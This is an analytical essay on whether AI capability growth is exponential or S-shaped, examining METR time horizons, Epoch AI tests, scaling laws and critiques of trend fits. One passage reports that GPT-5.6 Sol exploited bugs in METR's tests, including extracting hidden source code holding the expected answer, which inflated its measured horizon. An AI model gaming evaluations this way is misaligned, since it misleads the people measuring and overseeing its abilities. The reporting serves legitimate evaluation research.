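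AI research has stalled before, in periods known as AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed. These winters are often dated from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Critics of extrapolating steady progress cite them as evidence that years can pass between one S-curve and the next.

People who trust the long-run trend reply that the AI winters are hard to see in a graph of chess strength. The milestones support this. The program Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open, a tournament for human players, in 1977, in the middle of the first winter. Belle reached master level in 1983, between the two winters. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, during the second winter, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

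Chess was unusually well protected from the AI winters, however. Programs of that era improved largely by examining more positions per second, so cheaper computing made them stronger, and the second winter overlapped with the fastest decade in Nordhaus's figures. Belle came from Bell Labs and Deep Blue from IBM, neither of which depended on government AI grants. The chess record is therefore better evidence about the computing stack than about the health of AI research.

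Elsewhere, whole programmes shut down. After the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning report in 1973, the British government withdrew support for AI research at most universities. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programs, collapsed. Companies also lost faith in expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. Nobody kept a yearly score for expert systems that would show how much the winter slowed progress.

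So the winters did not visibly interrupt the chess graph, the best-known long measurement. Most of the field had no comparable measurement, so the graph is not evidence that AI in general kept advancing. But it does show that a capability can keep improving through a collapse in research funding if the improvement comes from cheaper computing. Scores on a modern benchmark could likewise keep rising for some time after researchers had stopped looking for new methods.

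### The technologies that people remember

Moore's law is famous because it lasted. Sood and colleagues found that almost all of the 25 technologies they studied improved much more slowly than Moore's law predicts, and only fibre optics and wireless data transfer came close. The median technology took roughly five years to double its performance. Even magnetic storage took 28 months, although Kryder's law predicts a doubling every 13 months.

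Their own sample is also biased. They chose markets partly because the records were long, and a technology entered the data only when someone sold a product based on it, so ideas that never left the laboratory are missing. That is a serious gap for anyone applying the results to AI, because the number of failed candidates behind each successful one largely determines how much searching a new S-curve takes.

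These histories show that technologies can grow through successive S-curves, and that the succession can end even when a faster alternative exists. They are far less useful for predicting when the next curve will begin. A forecaster who models AI on computing will expect the next method about when it is needed, while one who models it on airspeed could wait fifty years. Choosing between these models requires evidence about AI itself.

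## Can data distinguish an exponential from an S-curve before it bends?

For AI itself, the obvious evidence is METR's record of time horizons, and researchers have fitted both exponentials and S-curves to it. The two curves look alike early on, as in the epidemic example, so the record provides very little information about where a ceiling lies.

### Why the ceiling is so hard to estimate

An S-curve falls below the exponential it started on by exactly the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. To detect the ceiling when the curve has reached 5% of it, an analyst therefore needs measurements accurate to better than 5%. The analyst also has to estimate the early growth rate from the same data, and a slightly low estimate can hide part of the shortfall.

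The logistic formula has three unknowns, so three readings at equal intervals are enough to fix the curve. Suppose the first two readings are 10 and 20, and call the third x. The ceiling is then

K = 1 / (0.1 − 0.0025x)

| Third reading | Ceiling | Intervals from third reading to midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 200 | 1.9 |
| 39 | 400 | 3.1 |
| 39.5 | 800 | 4.2 |
| 39.9 | 4,000 | 6.6 |
| 40 | none | never |

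Raising the third reading by 5%, from 38 to 39.9, multiplies the ceiling by 20. A reading of 40 gives a pure exponential, and with a reading of 41 the same formula reaches infinity between three and four intervals after that reading.

Raising the ceiling of an S-curve twentyfold delays its midpoint by only a little over four doublings, so someone who believes that AI has enormous room to improve could still expect the midpoint within a few years.

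Time horizons are far less precise than these readings. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Measuring more models helps average out random errors, but nobody can expect to find a distant ceiling in data this imprecise.

### The Wharton forecast

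Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania looked for an inflection point by fitting a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They found one on 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their paper. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to data that ended in early 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future. Adding a few more models and using a different fitting method moved it into the past.

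The paper's two-part model puts the inflection point for base capabilities at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper was written. The evidence for both dates is thin. The sample has no models without reasoning after 22 October 2024, except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning. The base curve's inflection point therefore falls a month after the last clear observation of that curve. After that observation, the data show little more than the product of the two curves, and many different pairs of curves have nearly the same product.

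In the paper, the single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between each model's horizon and the curve. The square roots of these errors are about 5 and 18, apparently in minutes, so the S-curve seems to fit more than three times as well.

But METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which depend on the ratio between prediction and result. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, and then judged both curves by those errors. Suppose a curve predicts 1 minute for a model whose horizon is 2 minutes, and 110 minutes for a model whose horizon is 100. In minutes, the squared errors are 1 and 100, so the error on the stronger model counts a hundred times as much. In logarithms, they are 0.48 and 0.009, so the error on the weaker model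 counts about fifty times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, while a fit in logarithms gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5. METR's exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

Another result in the paper shows that the comparison means little. A version of the two-part model with exponentials in place of S-curves has an error of 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's single exponential. Yet shrinking its reasoning term to nearly nothing would make it match METR's curve almost perfectly. Its error is larger because it was fitted to the successes and failures on individual tasks, not to minimize this error.

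Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair, acknowledge that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and note that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible and write that data alone cannot rule out either that or a plateau. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and the paper does this better than it supports a plateau.

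The original title was a question, but the later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past and disclaims any rigorous forecast, but it now also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### What later models did to it

If the curve's inflection point was in June 2025, its ceiling is twice its level then. GPT-5 came out two months later, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives its horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. The fitted curve passes close to the recent models, so its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

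The paper's sample leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, although METR had published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. This result contradicts the single S-curve, because even the bottom of its confidence interval is above the curve's ceiling.

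In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the forecast first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up are repeated forecasts that solar power's growth was about to level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. People have repeatedly called a bend too early, but a list of failures can't show how often such calls are wrong because it leaves out the correct ones.

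The two-part model has to be judged separately because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then levels off. Results from early 2026 therefore couldn't count against it, but results from the autumn do. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models complete tasks about a working week long and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A defender could reply that a third S-curve has begun, but without independent evidence of a new method, they could explain away any result this way.

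Forecasters who trusted the exponential were wrong too, in the other direction. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied less than 20 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

### Curves that agree about the past

METR rejects logistic fits partly because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This is weak evidence against an S-curve, since an S-curve well short of its midpoint shows no obvious slowing either. METR's stronger reason is that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good argument against forecasting a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

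A re-analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches a similar conclusion from the results on individual tasks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. It then tries four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time. A straight line corresponds to an exponential time horizon, two other curves turn out to be faster than that, and one levels off. All four were about equally good at predicting results held back from the fit. Their average dates for a 50% success rate on much longer tasks are far apart:

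| Growth of ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher objected that the analysis left out models from before 2024, and that most of these shapes would fit those models badly. When the post's author added them, the four shapes still scored nearly the same, although none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink around 2024 well. The power law could have bent either way, and the data did not support the version that slows down. The data were therefore evidence against a slowdown that had already happened, but the curve that levels off later still fit.

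At the pace in Faisal's report, a horizon of one working week would grow to a working month by mid-2027, earlier than every average date in the table. This pace favours the faster curves for now, but it doesn't rule out a curve that levels off later.

A stricter test is to fit each curve to early data and see how well it predicts what came next. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves and four measures of capability, mainly by comparing predictions over the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including METR's time horizon. Several curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off, so the test could not show whether an S-curve would have predicted better.

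METR's time horizons also depend on its estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions behind those estimates and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time.

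An error that grows with task length could create a bend or hide one. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause such an error. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A slowdown among the best models would first appear on the longest tasks, which have the least reliable times.

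When the shape of the curve can't settle the question, knowing what drives the growth can help. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027 because RL will by then be a sizeable part of compute spending and can't keep growing so fast. The forecast may be wrong, but others can check the cause it gives.

### Betting on a trend's age

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests Lindy's law for people who don't trust any explanation of what drives the trend in AI capabilities. He applies it to the overall trend, which he dates from 2019. Because the trend has lasted seven years, he expects it to last about seven more and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

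The figure comes from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it ends within two years, it will have lasted nine years at most, and we are already at least seven ninths of the way through. A random moment falls in the last two ninths of a lifetime with probability 2/9:

chance of ending within s years = 1 − T / (T + s) = 1 − 7/9 ≈ 0.22

Here T is the trend's age. By this argument, the trend has a 50% chance of ending within the next seven years, so a confident forecast that it will plateau by 2028, or that it will still be running in 2033, needs a reason.

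The arithmetic is right, but the assumption behind it is hard to justify. It implies a particular Pareto distribution, a family in which very long durations are fairly common, and Alexander admits not knowing what that means for AI. The general formula raises T / (T + s) to a power, which Alexander sets to 1. The median remaining life is then seven years, but the average is infinite. If "about as long again" refers to the average instead, the power has to be 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years rises to 40%. The record of AI progress gives no reason to prefer either value.

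The starting date is just as debatable. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI finds that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. If the count starts with OpenAI's first reasoning model, the trend was a little over two years old in December 2026, and the rule gives it about a 47% chance of ending within another two years. That end could be a further acceleration as well as a slowdown.

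We also know more about AI than Lindy's law assumes. Compute costs money, and forecasters can estimate how long spending on it can keep growing. The 22% is a reasonable reminder not to expect a plateau just because all exponentials end eventually, but a forecaster with even a rough model of costs has better evidence.

### Exponential on which axis?

Every attempt to find a bend in the time horizon assumes that the horizon is a suitable scale for capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, as the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. The shape of the curve then depends on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, rises roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon rises exponentially. Lewis considers these essentially the same picture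 with the vertical axis stretched. On METR's tasks, every 6 percentage points of overall score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the score are exponential gains in the horizon.

METR's formula can produce an S-curve from the same progress as well. It makes a model's chance of success depend on the ratio of the model's time horizon to the length of the task. In a simple version, the chance is h / (h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the task length. Let the horizon double once per period:

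| Period | Doublings so far | Time horizon | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 minutes | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 6 | 6 | 8 hours | 89% |

The number of doublings rises in a straight line, the horizon rises exponentially, and the success rate follows a logistic curve with its inflection point at period 3. The success rate flattens because it can't exceed 100%, even though the models keep improving at the same pace.

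Lewis suspects that the exponential reflects how long people take on harder tasks. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, steady gains in AI ability will look exponential when measured in human working time. Treating hours as units of capability also leads to odd results. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so by that measure a single version update added more capability than all previous AI research.

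The best argument for measuring AI progress in hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can handle tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. Lewis takes this argument seriously but thinks the link between time horizons and economic value is loose.

Doublings of the time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But if it kept doubling at a constant rate across that range, ability must have grown faster after the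 horizon passed 30 minutes than before.

Part of the 2024 speed-up may come from how progress is measured. METR's task set combines very short tasks with longer ones, and Lewis argues that the longer ones probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Steady progress would then seem to accelerate as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. The ECI added many new reasoning benchmarks at about the same time. Both measures could therefore overstate the speed-up, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

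The apparent growth rate can also depend on which tasks are measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks was far shorter than the extrapolations and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

Whether progress is slowing depends on the scale used to measure it, but a complete halt would look flat on any scale that ranks the models correctly. The date an AI system first completes a particular task doesn't depend on the scale either, so forecasts of such dates are a better test of the rival views than the shape of a fitted curve.

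## What do measurements of AI capability show up to late 2026?

AI is improving fast on tasks that a computer can grade, and the pace has picked up since 2024. Measurements of open-ended work are fewer and more recent, and they show much weaker results. METR's time horizon is the main evidence for the fast improvement, and critics who doubt that the improvement carries over to real work focus on it most.

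### How METR computes a time horizon

METR tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. It measures task length because, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, agents seemed to have less trouble with single steps than with stringing many steps together. The calculation goes like this:

1. METR assembles tasks whose results a program can check. The set called Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
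2. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times between them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.
3. METR runs each AI model six times on every task. Staff then look for runs in which the model got a passing score without doing the work as intended.
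4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve for each model has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, a model with α = 5.6 and β = 0.8 has a horizon of 2^7, or 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 39 minutes.

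METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can even get a shorter 80% horizon.

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

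The horizon alone therefore can't show whether a model makes a mistake at a random point in a long task or can't do certain kinds of task. The statistical term for the first problem is *within-task hazards*, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that measuring them requires repeated runs of the same task.

### From seven months to about four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that the trend might have sped up.

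In early 2026 METR replaced the original 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models and got these doubling times:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
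| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR calls 196 days seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The figures for the whole period agree partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

A doubling time of 196 days means the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year. At 131 days it grows nearly sevenfold, and at 89 days about 17-fold. A forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting year the forecaster chooses.

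The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened it by about a fifth, because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new doubling time of 131 days is still within the original confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but the two task sets share 155 tasks, so the later result is not an independent replication.

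### METR ran short of hard tasks

By February 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks at least occasionally. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When so few tasks are beyond a model, its horizon depends on a few results and on how METR analyses them. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

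In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating was another problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. A long horizon could therefore reflect cheating rather than the ability to complete the tasks as intended.

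Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new measurements on 20 November. Some of the tasks they used would take people far longer than the earlier tasks. Faisal relays two headline figures from the news site The Information: a time horizon of a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR had found earlier for different starting years. Faisal doesn't give a starting year for the new figure, so it isn't clear evidence of a speed-up or a slowdown, but it does mean that the fast pace of the past few years has roughly held. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at this rate, which matches the time that passed. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, so METR could not have ruled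 out a 40-hour horizon in February. The human times for the new tasks are also mostly estimates.

### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also covers work that a program can't grade. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

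Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than METR's standard for work it would use.

These grades don't yield a doubling time, because they put models in rough categories and METR has only a few such tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgement-heavy tasks are by nature much harder to study and especially to quantify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often argued against expectations of sudden AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

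A low score on judgement is compatible with both slow growth and fast growth from a low starting point, and one year of category data isn't enough to tell which is happening.

### Did progress speed up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI used four measures to test whether AI progress had sped up. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several tests, ranging from school competitions to research-level problems. The fourth was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

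It then tried eight curves on each measure:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest
- a straight line that could bend once
- five curves that get steeper over time, from a gentle logarithmic one to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date

For the time horizon, the steeper curves therefore mean growth that is faster than exponential.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. For the time horizon, the first fit used data up to January 2024. To check that the result did not depend on any single model, Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with observations left out and with different rules for selecting models.

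Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the steeper curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the test is much better evidence that progress sped up than that it did so in a single break.

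Even if there was a clean break, reasoning training might not be the only cause. Over the same few months, developers also used more compute on each answer and relied more heavily on RL. Epoch AI treats the division between its two groups as a convenient label for all these changes.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people roughly three minutes, with 50% reliability, and this time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The benchmarks differ from METR's tasks, so the three minutes can't be compared with METR's hours, but the slower growth is some independent evidence that much of the recent gain comes from letting models work at length.

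WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup developers have not recently been training them for. That would explain the result and mean the speed-up is narrower than the other measures suggest. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change.

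The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to RL. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

More recent ECI scores have kept rising, without an obvious further speed-up. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Scores therefore rose 20 points in the first 14 months and 16 more by autumn 2026, a little over a year later. Lewis argues that equal steps on the ECI need not be equal gains in ability. The trend may differ within a single company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found faster progress at Anthropic but could not be certain of the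 cause.

### How well the time horizon holds up

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with time, using one flexible curve for all 26 AI systems. Their version predicted held-out results better and showed that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

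METR estimates that the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 6.5 doublings. Roughly three of those doublings fall in the flat stretch, so nearly half of the measured growth took relatively little improvement.

The flat stretch can't explain the fast pace of doublings since early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later. Those three and a half doublings all lie above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take.

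ErnestScribbler looked instead at how long the tasks take humans. METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. People who tried a task and failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, and counting them raises the AI horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time barely changes in any of these variations.

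METR suspects an error in the opposite direction. The people it hires come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. Both claims can be right, because failed attempts affect the estimate of how long a newcomer takes, while METR's caveat is about converting that estimate into the time an experienced employee would need.

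The growth rate is thus much better established than the horizons themselves, at least on tasks like METR's. Errors in the horizons can matter less for forecasting than they seem to. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach any given task length 3.3 doublings later than forecast. That delay is about two years if horizons double every seven months, as they used to, but only one year if they double every 3.6 months.

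### Shorter horizons inside the companies

Naam, an author and investor, argues that the trend on METR's tasks is a poor guide to real work. He uses figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) and Google's description of its model Gemini 4 Argon. Both concern work inside the companies, which is messier than a benchmark.

At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that forecasts and extrapolations exceed the companies' internal horizons by these factors:

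| Forecast or extrapolation | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, matched to the companies' own models | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress | 111 times | 114 times |
| METR's trend, for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

Extrapolating for the best models gives 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Faisal quotes an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

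These figures are consistent with OpenAI's own account from two months earlier, although they look very low beside it. In its September instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some very long tasks like these and still fail on more than a fifth of the 20-minute ones.

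Naam's addendum responds to three criticisms, including that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Naam extrapolates time horizons by converting ECI scores, not from METR measurements, so any error in the conversion carries over into the ratios. The 80% level adds to the uncertainty because it depends on the shape of METR's fitted curve. The re-analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. An error of that size could greatly change a 33-fold gap.

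Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam has little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. Public benchmarks don't show a large lead. In Lee's results, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the overall ECI, two points below GPT-6 Astra, and 167 on software engineering, three points above it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

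The criticism about impossible tasks has more force than it may seem to. Employees sometimes give an agent a task that nobody could complete as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. METR removes such tasks when it finds them. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours on tasks that are possible, and use the simple success formula h / (h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the task length. A few impossible tasks at every length would change the measured horizons as follows:

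| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 19% | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | none |

The 80% horizon falls toward zero as the share of impossible tasks approaches 20%, while the 50% horizon shrinks by less than half. An internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do.

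The 50% level is more informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon. The simple formula gives a ratio of four, so the agents fail on short tasks more often than it predicts. This would happen if some of the tasks were impossible.

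Two hours is still far less than a working week, and impossible tasks can't account for most of that difference. Part of it may arise because OpenAI's researchers already know their projects, while METR's contractors are new to the work. If a researcher needs a quarter of the time a contractor would, a task that METR rates at 40 hours would take 10 hours inside OpenAI. Messiness probably accounts for much of the rest. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, so Naam's finding is further evidence of a limitation that METR had already described.

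Slow growth on real work would damage METR's forecasts more than a large gap would. A 20-fold gap between the time horizons on METR's tasks and on real work is 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months at METR's latest pace. If both horizons double at that pace, AI will reach each level on real work 16 months later, but the delay will keep getting longer if the real-work horizon grows more slowly. Naam reports much slower growth at OpenAI between June and October.

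Impossible tasks alone don't explain that, because a constant share of them lowers the horizon without changing its doubling time. A change in the mix of tasks might explain it. OpenAI's September post describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work. If vaguer or riskier assignments became more common at every length, measured progress would slow even while the models improved. But OpenAI also reports that agents succeed more often at the more complex tasks. Naam's growth figures are an early warning rather than an established trend, because four months is only slightly more than one doubling at METR's pace.

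### Where growth is clear and where it isn't

AI models are nearing the maximum score on many tests of checkable tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Scores this high can't rise much further, so they no longer indicate how close the underlying method is to its limit.

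In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside its main set of tasks, although the horizons differed widely between fields. It also found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did. Code that passes every test can still need hours of repair before a colleague would accept it.

Nobody has yet measured a growth rate over several years for AI on work that depends on judgement. The best models fall short of people on the few such tasks METR has tried, though they did better in 2026 than in 2025. Choosing a research direction depends on judgement and is hard to grade, so a doubling time from coding tasks is a poor basis for predicting when AI will be good at it.

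## Which separate S-curves can be identified in AI?

Time horizons and benchmark indices measure finished models, so they combine the effects of everything a developer did to build them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but Anthropic's internal capability index gives them 127 and 142.5 points respectively, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The gap arose after pretraining, so at least two processes drive the scores. This comparison doesn't show whether each process follows an S-curve.

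### Pretraining has diminishing returns but no visible ceiling

Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. (Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale.) Loss falls in a regular way as developers add data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The standard formula is the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022:

L(N, D) = E + c₁/N^α + c₂/D^β

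N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Researchers estimate the constants from experiments. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size against the amount of data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the first such laws, in 2020, favoured larger models, while the 2022 version favoured growing the model and the data at the same pace.

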